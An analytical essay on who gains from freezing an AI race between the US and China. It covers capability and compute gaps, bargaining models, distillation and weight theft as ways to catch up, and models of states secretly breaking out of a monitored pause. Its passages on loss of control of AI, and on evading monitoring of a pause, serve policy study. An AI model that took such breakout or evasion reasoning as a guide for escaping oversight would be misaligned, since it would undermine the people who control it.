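# Leaders, laggards and the distributive problem of freezing an AI race

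## What a freeze would hold in place

A freeze on frontier AI is an agreed or imposed halt to building AI systems more capable than the best that already exist. Countries and companies would enter it from unequal positions, and those behind would give up the chance to catch up for as long as it lasted. The agreement could therefore be worth much more to one party than to another. That creates a distributive problem, a dispute over who gains how much from a deal that could leave everyone better off.

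The problem surfaced publicly in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay over the weekend of the 12th calling for slower development. Leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, according to Martin in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Chinese commentators took it differently. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a report for the state-run Global Times, quoted the telecoms expert Ma Jihua, who said that when you are ahead and staying ahead gets harder, "you want everyone else to slow down". Ma's guess about motives is harder to check than his point that a slowdown favours whoever is ahead, which holds even if all the company heads are sincere.

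An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, a program runs the model on enormous amounts of data and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the outputs. Training a model and running it for customers both require chips, data centres and electricity, which are together called compute. Frontier AI means the most capable models of the moment. Most companies that build them keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, but some publish the weights. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, and a later freeze cannot undo their release. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described one case, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to release this way in July so that companies and governments could adapt it and run it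 on their own machines.

### Freeze, pause, pacing and ban

A pause is a freeze that its backers intend to end on a set date or once some condition is met. Under pacing, developers keep improving their models, but deliberately more slowly than they could. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, gives the example of capping the compute that companies use for research while they continue to sell their existing models. A ban prohibits one kind of system, such as an AI that designs and trains its own successors without human oversight, and leaves everyone free to build other systems as fast as they like.

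The September calls were for pacing, which Martin attributes to a fatalism in the industry. On this view, if someone can invent a technology, someone eventually will, so an indefinite pause is impractical and the best hope is to slow development enough to get safeguards right in time. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) pointed out that the industry had no agreed standard for "paced" development. It might mean thresholds for what models can do, limits on compute, or a rule about how a company splits its resources between running current models and developing new ones. The choice matters because each would hold something different in place, and the gap between leader and laggard is not the same size in each.

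This debate tends to mix two questions. The first is whether everyone could gain from restraint, because slower development lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would hit leader and laggard alike. On this question, Martin says the companies see a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. The second question, which is the subject here, is how the parties would divide the gains. It would remain even if they trusted each other completely, because two rivals can both prefer a freeze to none and still disagree about when it starts and what it counts.

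### Months behind, points behind

Being ahead in AI can mean having better models on the market, owning more compute, holding stronger unreleased models, having more customers, or improving faster. The United States leads China on most of these measures, but the size of its lead appears to vary widely between them.

The most common measure of the gap is how long ago the leader's best model reached the level of the laggard's best model today. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of ability into one index, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI, the US government's test centre for AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. In November Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put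 the American companies' lead at six to nine months. Later that month Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months, citing export controls on chips and a crackdown on training with the outputs of American models.

Chinese media prefer to give the gap as a percentage. Qi cites 2.7%, from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3% in October, the lowest on record. Fortune (2026) reported that the Stanford comparison uses scores from Arena, a site that rates models much as chess players are rated. Users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into points, on a scale where a 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a percentage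 difference in scores means little by itself.

If the top model scores about 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which gives the leader an expected vote share of 1/(1 + 10^(−40/400)), or roughly 56%. In May 2023, according to Fortune, OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. A 300-point lead implies about 85% of the votes, so the gap has narrowed substantially.

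A 2.7% gap is also compatible with a lag of many months. Scores rose from 1,300 to 1,500 points between May 2023 and March 2026, or about six points a month, and at that rate 40 points take nearly seven months. This estimate is rough because progress was not steady and the 1,500 is an assumption. But it suggests that 2.7% and seven months may be much the same gap in different units, so a Chinese official who cites the percentage and an American who cites the months could agree on the facts.

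The gap between Chinese and American models depends on the task. Axios reported that in July Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which is building the visible part of websites. In the broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. But The Decoder reported that it trailed leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software vulnerabilities. An earlier estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Epoch AI's own index shows an average gap of four months between the best open-weight and closed models since January 2026, though this does not strictly compare countries. For a freeze meant to limit dangerous abilities, the wider gap in cyberattack ability is probably a better guide than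 the gap in front-end coding.

### Compute

The American lead in computing power is much larger. Parrack estimates it at about nine to one, and Wang at roughly seven to one. Analysts usually count chips in "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this means dividing a chip's peak number of operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. A large training run also depends on how well thousands of chips work together and how good their software is, which peak speed doesn't measure.

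Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) shows how such an estimate is made for a single site, a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye estimated the buildings' power from the type, size and number of cooling units in satellite images, then assumed the buildings were filled with the chips Huawei was selling at the time. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older chips. The total is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Only two of the Chinese sites examined are likely to match or slightly exceed this total. Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that is the world's largest, has about 14 times as much computing capacity.

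That puts Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2, with an interval of about 3% to 12%. The sales figures that Cottier and Bye use also show a large gap. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, while Colossus 2 alone has over 1.1 million H100-equivalents. China's total is higher than Huawei's sales because its companies also run other chips, including imported ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in its database of data centres, projects that the site will have only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

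Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip, and find that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei. The nine-to-one ratio compares what the two countries already have, 14 to one compares two building sites, and 25 to one compares what two companies are adding. Nvidia sells to the whole world and Huawei is not China's only source of chips, so the last ratio does not translate directly into a national one. Still, when additions are more lopsided than the existing stock, the stock tends to become more lopsided.

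The United States has nine times China's compute but a lead of only seven months, partly because a country does not need all its chips to train one good model. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China can reach a critical mass, enough to match the scale of leading American training runs, while remaining far behind in total. The paper put that scale at about 100,000 chips. Colossus 2 already has far more, and the paper expects a single frontier model to need millions by 2030, so the argument weakens with time. Chinese companies also get more out of the compute they have. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US federal agencies accused six of them of training on American models, but that analysts think efficiency is also part of the explanation.

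### What the rankings leave out

All the capability figures above cover models that outsiders can test. CAISI's chart, for instance, compares the most capable publicly released American and Chinese models. Companies also have models they haven't released. OpenAI, for example, cancelled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns. An unreleased model doesn't raise its owner's public score, but it may still be useful inside the company, especially for research on the next model. The company would still have it under a freeze on training.

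The gap in customers is harder to express as a ratio. American companies earn far more revenue, according to Wang, and no Chinese rival comes close to their spending. Brookings compares the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 with Alibaba's plan for just over $53 billion across three years. But China's policymakers and most of its AI industry, Brookings adds, care more about efficient models and getting AI into use than about racing to build the most powerful system. Lower prices help them do this; Kimi K3, for example, cost 40% less than Opus 4.8. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. China is plainly ahead in one input, electricity, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*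 (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests this could help narrow the gap.

A company with more compute can also do research faster, because it can run more experiments at once and put more AI systems to work on it. A lead in compute today is therefore partly a lead in capability later. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research something like 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. That is close to the square root of 3.5, which would mean that quadrupling compute doubles research speed. The estimate is tentative, but if it is even roughly right, comparing today's models understates the leader's advantage.

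The effect of an agreement therefore depends heavily on which of these leads it covers. Suppose it limits only research, as in Parrack's version of pacing, and the United States has nine units of compute to China's one. If each country uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 units left for running AI in the economy and the armed forces, while China has half a unit. The American advantage in use nearly doubles, to 17 to one, even though research compute is equal. A limit on new data centres would instead hold the compute ratio constant and leave both sides free to find better methods, which should suit companies that already rely on efficiency. If the agreement covered only releases, unreleased models would keep improving.

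### The order among companies

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier champions with a changing group of dozens of Chinese contenders. Martin names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as the four leading American companies. In July, Axios measured Kimi K3 against models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the largest data centre belongs to SpaceX, which, like xAI, is Elon Musk's. There is a similar mismatch between models and hardware in China, where Huawei owns the chips at Horinger but DeepSeek and Moonshot made the models that have alarmed American investors and officials.

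The gaps between companies are also smaller than the gap between countries, and they could shift quickly. Parrack estimates a compute ratio of 3.5 to one between companies, compared with nine to one between countries. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute in a single effort and the United States might not. The ranking of Chinese companies has already changed without any pooling. A freeze in early 2025, when DeepSeek wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks, would have kept DeepSeek in place as China's best-known challenger. By July 2026, that challenger was Moonshot.

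## Why the same freeze is worth more to the leader

Each party would judge a freeze by comparing what it gets under the agreement with what it expects to get by continuing to race. The leader probably does better than the laggard in both cases, so being ahead doesn't by itself determine who gains more from stopping. A small bargaining model shows how the comparison works.

### A worked example

Suppose that a leader and a laggard compete for a prize worth 100 points, which stands for everything advanced AI would bring to whoever builds it first. Each side loses 5 points by racing, and the race carries a 30% risk of a catastrophe that destroys the prize. If there is no catastrophe, the leader has a 60% chance of winning. Under a freeze, neither side loses those 5 points, the risk falls to 10%, and the two divide the benefits of existing AI and of whatever they later build more carefully. For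 simplicity, those benefits are also worth 100 points. All these numbers are illustrative.

Racing is then worth 0.7 × 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 37 points to the leader and 0.7 × 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 23 points to the laggard, or 60 in all. A freeze is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. The leader wants at least 37 of those 90 points, or about 41%. The laggard wants at least 23, which leaves up to 67 for the leader, or about 74%. The bargaining range, the divisions that both sides prefer to no agreement, therefore runs from about 41% to 74% for the leader.

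Now suppose the freeze locks in current positions, which give the leader 80% of the points. The leader gets 72 points, nearly twice what it expects from racing. The laggard gets 18, which is 5 fewer than it expects from racing, so it refuses a freeze that would raise the total by half. The laggard does worse under this freeze because its 20% share is only half its 40% chance of winning the race. If the freeze gave the leader 60%, the same as its chance of winning, the laggard would still be behind, but it would get 36 points and accept.

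A side payment of 5 points from the leader would fix this, whether it comes as money, access to models or something else the laggard values. The laggard would then have 23 points, the same as it expects from racing, and the leader would have 67, which is 30 more than it expects from racing. The leader would gain from the freeze with any payment below 35. A payment of 20 would leave each side 15 points better off than racing, but nothing in the model makes the parties choose that even split.

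Changing one assumption at a time moves these limits:

| Assumption changed | Leader's share that both accept | Payment that makes the 80% freeze acceptable to both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% to 74% | 5 to 35 |
| Leader's chance of winning falls to 0.4 | 26% to 59% | 19 to 49 |
| Laggard believes racing adds no risk | 41% to 66% | 13 to 35 |
| Both believe racing adds no risk | 54% to 66% | 13 to 23 |
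| Each subtracts half the rival's payoff from its own | 52% to 63% | 15 to 25 |
| Each subtracts all of the rival's payoff | 58% | exactly 20 |

If both sides expect the laggard to overtake, the values of racing swap, to 23 for the leader and 37 for the laggard. Today's leader should then accept as little as 26%, because it would probably lose the race. The laggard gives up more by freezing, and the payment needed for an 80% freeze rises from 5 to 19. So expectations about catch-up speed can matter more than the current ranking.

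The parties may also disagree about the odds. If each believes its own chance of winning is 60%, each wants at least 37 points, and 90 is still enough to satisfy both. But if each puts its own chance above about 71%, each wants more than 45 points, and no division of the 90 satisfies both. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives private information as one reason states miss bargains that both would prefer to fighting. States know things about their own strength and resolve that rivals don't, and they have an incentive to misrepresent them. Unreleased AI models are an obvious example of such private information.

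Beliefs about danger work in a similar way. A laggard that thinks racing is no riskier than a freeze puts both risks at 10%, so it values racing at 0.9 × 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 31 points. It then wants a payment of 13 points to accept the freeze, and a leader that still believes in the 30% risk should be willing to pay it. Because the leader's fear gets a sceptical laggard better terms, a worried laggard has a reason to hide its worry. If neither side thinks racing adds risk, the only gain from the freeze is the 10 points they save by not racing.

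### Choosing a deal before enforcing it

Krasner, a political scientist, studied this kind of dispute in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), which examines how states settled the rules for broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and observation from space. He argued that the states were fighting over which point on the Pareto frontier to choose. The usual approach had treated such problems as market failures, in which states miss a mutual gain because they lack information or good institutions. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes at which no party can do better without another doing worse. In the example above, every division of the 90 points lies on the frontier, and the race, at 37 and 23, lies well inside it.

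Krasner argues that relative power largely decided the outcomes. Where power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles, as in radio broadcasting and remote sensing, no shared rules emerged and the stronger states did as they pleased. States set up common rules when power was more even, but later fought over them when new technologies changed which states were strong. This suggests that a very large lead could prevent a freeze altogether, if the leader can get most of what it wants without one, and that a laggard which grows stronger during a freeze will want to reopen the terms.

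Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models the choice of a deal and its enforcement together. Two states choose between two agreements. Both prefer either agreement to none, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out until one gives in, and both lose something in every period without a deal. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which either can cheat for some time before the other notices and retaliates.

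It was already well known that agreements are easier to enforce when states care about the future, because the threat of losing later cooperation deters cheating. Fearon showed that the same patience makes the first stage harder. If the states don't settle at once, the expected time until they agree is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x − y is the difference between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are the yearly costs to each state of having no agreement, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. In one of Fearon's examples the difference is 1, each side's cost is 5 and the discount rate is 10% a year. The expected wait is one year, and the states have a 63% chance of settling within that year. A discount rate of 5% makes the expected wait two years, and a rate of 2% makes it five.

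A patient state has more to gain by holding out because a better deal brings benefits every year the agreement lasts. It also loses less by waiting, since it values next year's cooperation almost as much as this year's. When the benefits will end sooner, states have less reason to spend time arguing over them. A six-month pause would therefore give the United States and China relatively little to fight about. A freeze meant to last for decades would fix their ranking for that long, so both would have reason to hold out for better terms.

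The historical evidence for this is suggestive. Fearon points out that territorial disputes, where any settlement is likely to last, can go on for generations, as Russia and Japan's dispute over the Kuril Islands has. Central banks, by contrast, often agree quickly on short-term joint action in currency markets. These are broad comparisons between very different problems, and Fearon had no direct measure of how patient the governments were.

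The leader in an arms race can be the side that holds out. In a June 1955 memo, John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon reads the memo as the reasoning of someone who knows the arms race is costly but expects the other side to tire of it first. An American official who expects export controls to widen the gap in compute could make much the same argument against an early freeze.

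In this model, states that expect cheating to go undetected have no reason to bargain seriously, because any deal would soon collapse. Once they can detect it, the terms start to matter and they bargain hard over them. Better ways to monitor data centres would therefore make an AI freeze more feasible but also make the dispute over its terms more serious.

Unequal deals also need better monitoring than equal ones. Fearon derives the longest delay in detecting cheating that an agreement can survive. This limit is shorter when one side gets a poor share, because that side loses less if cooperation ends. Suppose full cooperation produces 1 unit a year, a cheater receives 1.5 units a year until the other side notices, and each side loses 0.5 a year when both cheat. Moving from an even split to 80/20 then shortens the longest tolerable delay by 38%. A leader that pushes for the largest share the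 laggard will accept may therefore get an agreement that fails because inspectors can't detect cheating soon enough.

The result about long standoffs depends partly on allowing only two possible deals. Standard models predict immediate agreement when negotiators can offer any compromise and know each other's position. Fearon notes that some models still produce long standoffs when negotiators don't know each other's position, because each side uses delay to show that it is tough. Talks among many parties may go faster, because a party that holds out risks seeing the others sign without it. That threat might work on a smaller AI company, but not on the United States or China, since a freeze would be worth little if either stayed out.

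### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

The basic example assumes that each side cares only about its own points. Realists in international relations doubt that states behave this way. Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) criticised the then-popular view that institutions can help states cooperate without an authority above them. Realists argue that a state may reject a deal that benefits it if a rival benefits more, because the rival could later turn its extra gains into military or bargaining power.

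Grieco expressed this as U = V − k(W − V), where V is a state's own payoff, W is its rival's and k measures how much the gap matters. When k is 1, the state ranks outcomes by its own payoff minus half its rival's. In the example, the laggard then scores the race at 23 − 18.5 = 4.5 and the 80% freeze at 18 − 36 = −18. Each point of payment raises its score by 1.5, because the laggard gains a point and the leader loses one. The laggard therefore needs a payment of 15 to accept the freeze, three times as much as before. The leader also minds the transfer more, so the most it will pay falls from 35 to 25.

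As k grows without limit, each side in effect subtracts all of its rival's payoff from its own. The leader is 14 points ahead in the race, so the only payment both will accept is the one that keeps it 14 points ahead under the freeze. That payment is 20, which leaves the leader with 52 points and the laggard with 38. Each is 15 points better off than in the race, but because the gap is unchanged, neither counts this as a gain or has any reason to sign.

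Scholars long debated how much states care about such gaps. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern to the constraints that states face, whereas earlier work had traced it to their preferences. On this view, a government may care about the gap only because it expects a stronger rival to use its strength. What the laggard should ask for in return for an AI freeze therefore depends on what the leader could do with its lead while the freeze lasts. A laggard should ask for closer to 15 points if it fears military pressure, and closer to 5 if it fears only lost sales.

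Snidal found that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's model rested on assumptions that avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof that the result didn't depend on them. Even if Snidal is right, his result is little reassurance here, because only two countries are near the frontier of AI. It may be more reassuring for agreements among companies, since there are more of them.

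Fearon adds that scholars often mistake ordinary bargaining for fear of relative gains. A government that pushes hard for its own high-technology firms may just want a larger share of the gains. A true relative-gains problem is a commitment problem, in which a state can't credibly promise not to exploit the strength that the agreement gives it. It blocks cooperation only if the parties also can't divide the gains in a way that preserves the balance of power. In the example, they can preserve it with a payment of 20. Finding the right payment may be hard in practice, because nobody knows how many cheap model subscriptions would offset a military advantage.

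An agreement can also disadvantage one side while leaving the status quo in place. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives the example of the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed a line that China had largely imposed after the war of 1962. China kept what it had, while India accepted less than it wanted, so India lost relative to other conceivable terms. A freeze at current capabilities would disadvantage an ambitious laggard in much the same way.

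The commitment problem gets worse if one side expects to grow stronger. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* explains that a party whose bargaining strength is about to rise can't credibly promise not to use it later. A rival that cares more about the future is more tempted to choose a damaging conflict now. A leader that expects the laggard to overtake it may therefore distrust any freeze that lets the laggard keep catching up, even if today's terms are generous.

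### A danger that both sides share

An obvious objection is that this bargaining makes sense over tariffs but not over a technology that might kill everyone. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven in Belgium, argues that the harm from losing control of superintelligent AI would be shared. A nuclear warhead mainly harms the enemy, but an uncontrolled AI would also threaten its developer. If that harm is large enough, a state should want to stop for purely selfish reasons.

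The worked example understates this, because it treats catastrophe as only the loss of the prize. Suppose that each side also loses D points in a catastrophe. Each side's expected extra loss is then 0.3D under racing and 0.1D under a freeze, so freezing reduces it by 0.2D. The laggard was 5 points short of accepting the 80% freeze, so it accepts without any payment once D reaches 25, a quarter of the value of the prize. That threshold should seem very low to anyone who believes these probabilities and thinks the catastrophe could be human extinction.

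But the danger does not determine how the parties should divide the benefits. If D is 100, the bargaining range widens to between 19% and 97%, and the gain they can argue over grows from 30 points to 70, which gives them more reason to agree but also more to disagree about. Fearon's formula implies that the danger should still speed up agreement, because raising each side's yearly loss from having no agreement from 5 to 10 cuts the expected wait from a year to six months. A large danger that both sides recognise probably makes a freeze much more likely, even if the terms are lopsided.

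This conclusion holds only if both sides believe the freeze reduces the danger. If the laggard thinks racing carries a 12% risk, only two points more than freezing, it will accept the 80% freeze without payment only when D is at least 610. If it thinks racing adds no risk, no value of D is enough. Concern about relative gains also weakens the argument. When each side subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own, the threshold rises from 25 to 225. When each subtracts all of it, the shared harm cancels out of the decision.

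A laggard may be harder to persuade even if it agrees with the leader about the danger. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the paper on which the KU Leuven essay is based, model two states that each choose to race or to pause. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI. Each state weighs the cost of that catastrophe, C, against the value of winning safely, which is set at 1. If the leader is pausing, the laggard will pause too when

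C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1,

where W is the advantage of winning over losing, s is the 85% chance that a racing winner stays in control, B is the boost from racing, and P is the leader's chance of winning when both pause. The condition for the leader is the same with 1 − P in place of P, so the laggard's threshold is higher whenever the leader is the favourite.

Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1), B is 0.75, the value in Roussel and colleagues' case of moderate uncertainty, and P is again 0.6. The leader is willing to pause alongside the laggard once C reaches 0.41, but the laggard is willing only once C reaches 1.11. Racing against a paused rival would raise the laggard's chance of winning from 40% to 59%, and the leader's from 60% to 76%. The laggard therefore gains more from breaking the freeze. Because it is still less likely to win, it is also less likely to be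 the one that loses control.

A smaller advantage from winning makes both sides more willing to pause. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, so that W is 0.7, the laggard's threshold falls from 1.11 to 0.48. This supports sharing benefits even between states that fear the same catastrophe. A bigger lead makes the laggard less willing to pause. If P is 0.8 and W is 1, then for any C between 0.27 and 1.81 the leader prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, while the laggard prefers to race. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. They give both states the same estimate of C and leave differing beliefs to future work. A laggard that takes the danger less seriously than the leader would be even harder to persuade to pause.

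## How a laggard catches up, and why it wants to do so first

In the worked example, the laggard had a fixed 40% chance of winning the race. In practice that chance depends on how fast the laggard is catching up, and some of its speed comes from diffusion, the flow of methods, models and know-how from the leader to laggards. A freeze would gradually end this flow, because a leader that has stopped produces nothing new to copy.

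### What a laggard can copy

Any laggard can read the leader's published research, build on open-weight models, and hire people who have worked for the leader. Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, told senators in April 2026 that the secret behind a training method may be a few sentences long (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She said researchers often carry such secrets in their heads to a new employer or country. The laggard can then skip the many failed experiments the leader may have run before it found the method that worked, which is a large part of why imitation costs less than discovery.

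Stealing a model's weights would save even more, because the thief would get the model without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. A leading model's weights probably take up several terabytes, so copying them out is difficult but possible. Known thefts have been smaller. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. Stolen chip designs are less useful than stolen weights, because few factories outside Taiwan's TSMC can make the most advanced chips.

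Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A laggard sends huge numbers of questions to the leader's model through the leader's ordinary commercial service, then trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that distillation undermines export controls because it gives foreign companies another way to close the lead that the controls protect. Toner thinks it helps Chinese companies but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Distillation can speed up or replace only some stages of training, and Chinese researchers have good ideas of their own.

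Leaders can narrow these channels. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information to detect distillation, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026). Google also stopped showing users the intermediate reasoning of its Gemini models, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* attributes to concern about distillation. But stricter checks also catch legitimate customers, as Toner points out, so a company that sells access to its models can't prevent distillation completely.

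A laggard can't pass the leader by copying alone. It also needs its own research, which depends on how much compute a single project can use. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5% to 10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. It argued that China could catch up or even lead if it concentrated its compute better than the United States did.

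### Gan's model of catch-up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combined copying and research in one model. It begins at a future point when the leader's AI can automate the engineering work of building AI, which counts as a capability of 0. It ends at a capability of 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed gets there in 18 months. If F is the leader's capability and B is the laggard's, the laggard's progress each month is

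dB/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − B).

The term before the plus sign is the laggard's own research. Its starting speed is a, and e^(γt) is the growth in its research capacity as the laggard adds compute. The ratio φ(B)/φ(0) is how much AI research speeds up as AI improves. The term after the plus sign is diffusion, which closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month and stops if the laggard overtakes the leader. Gan sets δ at 10.6%. Compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of compute, much as in Parrack's estimate, so research capacity doubles every year.

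A laggard that starts six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. If the leader halts, the laggard needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because there is less to copy as the gap closes.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the leader has halted and the laggard is six steps behind. At first the laggard advances one step a month, 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. Its research continues at the same pace, but diffusion slows as the gap closes, to 0.4 a month when three steps remain and to nothing at the end. The laggard covers the first three steps in just under four months and the last three in just over eight. If it managed one step a month entirely through its own research, it would need only six months to catch up.

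The 12 months, however, is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, along with a lag of four to eight months. Gan then worked out how much diffusion would make the two figures consistent. In the simplified version, a lag of four months implies a diffusion share of 94%, and a lag of eight months implies 58%. The 81% is therefore only as reliable as the guesses behind it, and Gan says it is not a direct measurement.

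In this calibration (the set of numbers chosen for the model), the laggard's own research is also very slow, progressing only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. A laggard with as much compute as the leader and no diffusion, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times China's compute. That would put China at about 11% of the leader's compute and make its own research about a third as fast. This falls between two of Gan's other cases, which have catch-up times of 7.6 and 9.1 months. So the 12-month catch-up time may be too long, if today's ratio still holds when the scenario begins.

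The leader could gain time by slowing the laggard. Halving diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the speed of the laggard's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. The leader could also slow down without stopping. It keeps its lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the laggard's own research, which in this calibration takes only about 0.86% of its compute. The leader would need much more compute to stay ahead of a stronger laggard.

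### A pause that gets harder to police

Suppose both countries now stop improving their AI but continue safety research. In Gan's scenario, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a two-year joint pause cuts this to 7%. That assumes whichever country finishes first also ends the danger from the other's AI. If it doesn't, the pause leaves the risk at 79%.

The gap in capability stays fixed during the pause, but both countries keep adding compute. A laggard that secretly resumes work on the first day would need 12 months to reach the frozen leader. If it waited a year before resuming, it would need 8.6 months, and if it waited two years, 5.7. The leader therefore has less and less time to discover the breach and restart. This happens only because the agreement lets compute grow, so a cap on research compute would prevent it.

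Gan then asks whether monitoring can deter cheating. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats, and an open race is worth 1.0. If monitors discover a breakout in time, the other country restarts and the cheat gets only the 1.0 of an open race. A 32% chance of discovery is just enough to deter cheating, because the expected value of cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. Deterrence in this sense is weak protection, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

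As the available time shrinks, monitoring must become more intensive to keep the chance of discovery at 32%, and this costs more. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on it, since that is all it gains from the agreement. At Gan's baseline cost, the agreement needs a response time of at least 6.9 months, and the laggard's catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9. Changing one assumption moves the date considerably:

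| Assumption changed | Last month in which both would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader gets 60% of control over the outcome instead of 50% | 2.9 |

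Matched safety research helps by making the agreement safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. The 31.8-month figure follows from the pause's planned length of 36 months. After 31.8 months, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up. The 60% case matters most for the distributive problem, and it agrees with Fearon's result that unequal deals are harder to enforce.

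Gan calls the calibration behind these dates illustrative and says no evidence guides the values each country places on survival and control. The results are also sensitive to the assumed risks. When Gan uses the scenario's own catastrophe risks instead of the example's milder ones, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a breach, so its threat to restart isn't credible. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

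In the model, being overtaken, even briefly, also counts as a decisive loss. Yet if the laggard cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. The better-supported result is that a secret restart becomes faster if compute grows during a pause, whatever the exact numbers.

### Taking risks from behind

A laggard can also speed up by taking less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that each have a fixed capability and choose a safety level between 0 and 1. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 if it doesn't care which team succeeds to 1 if it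 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams each know only their own capability, x, each chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. When e is 1, a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 75% safety, and a team with 0.5 chooses 25%. The weaker team takes more risk because it wins only if its rival is even weaker, so it gives up little by making a win less safe.

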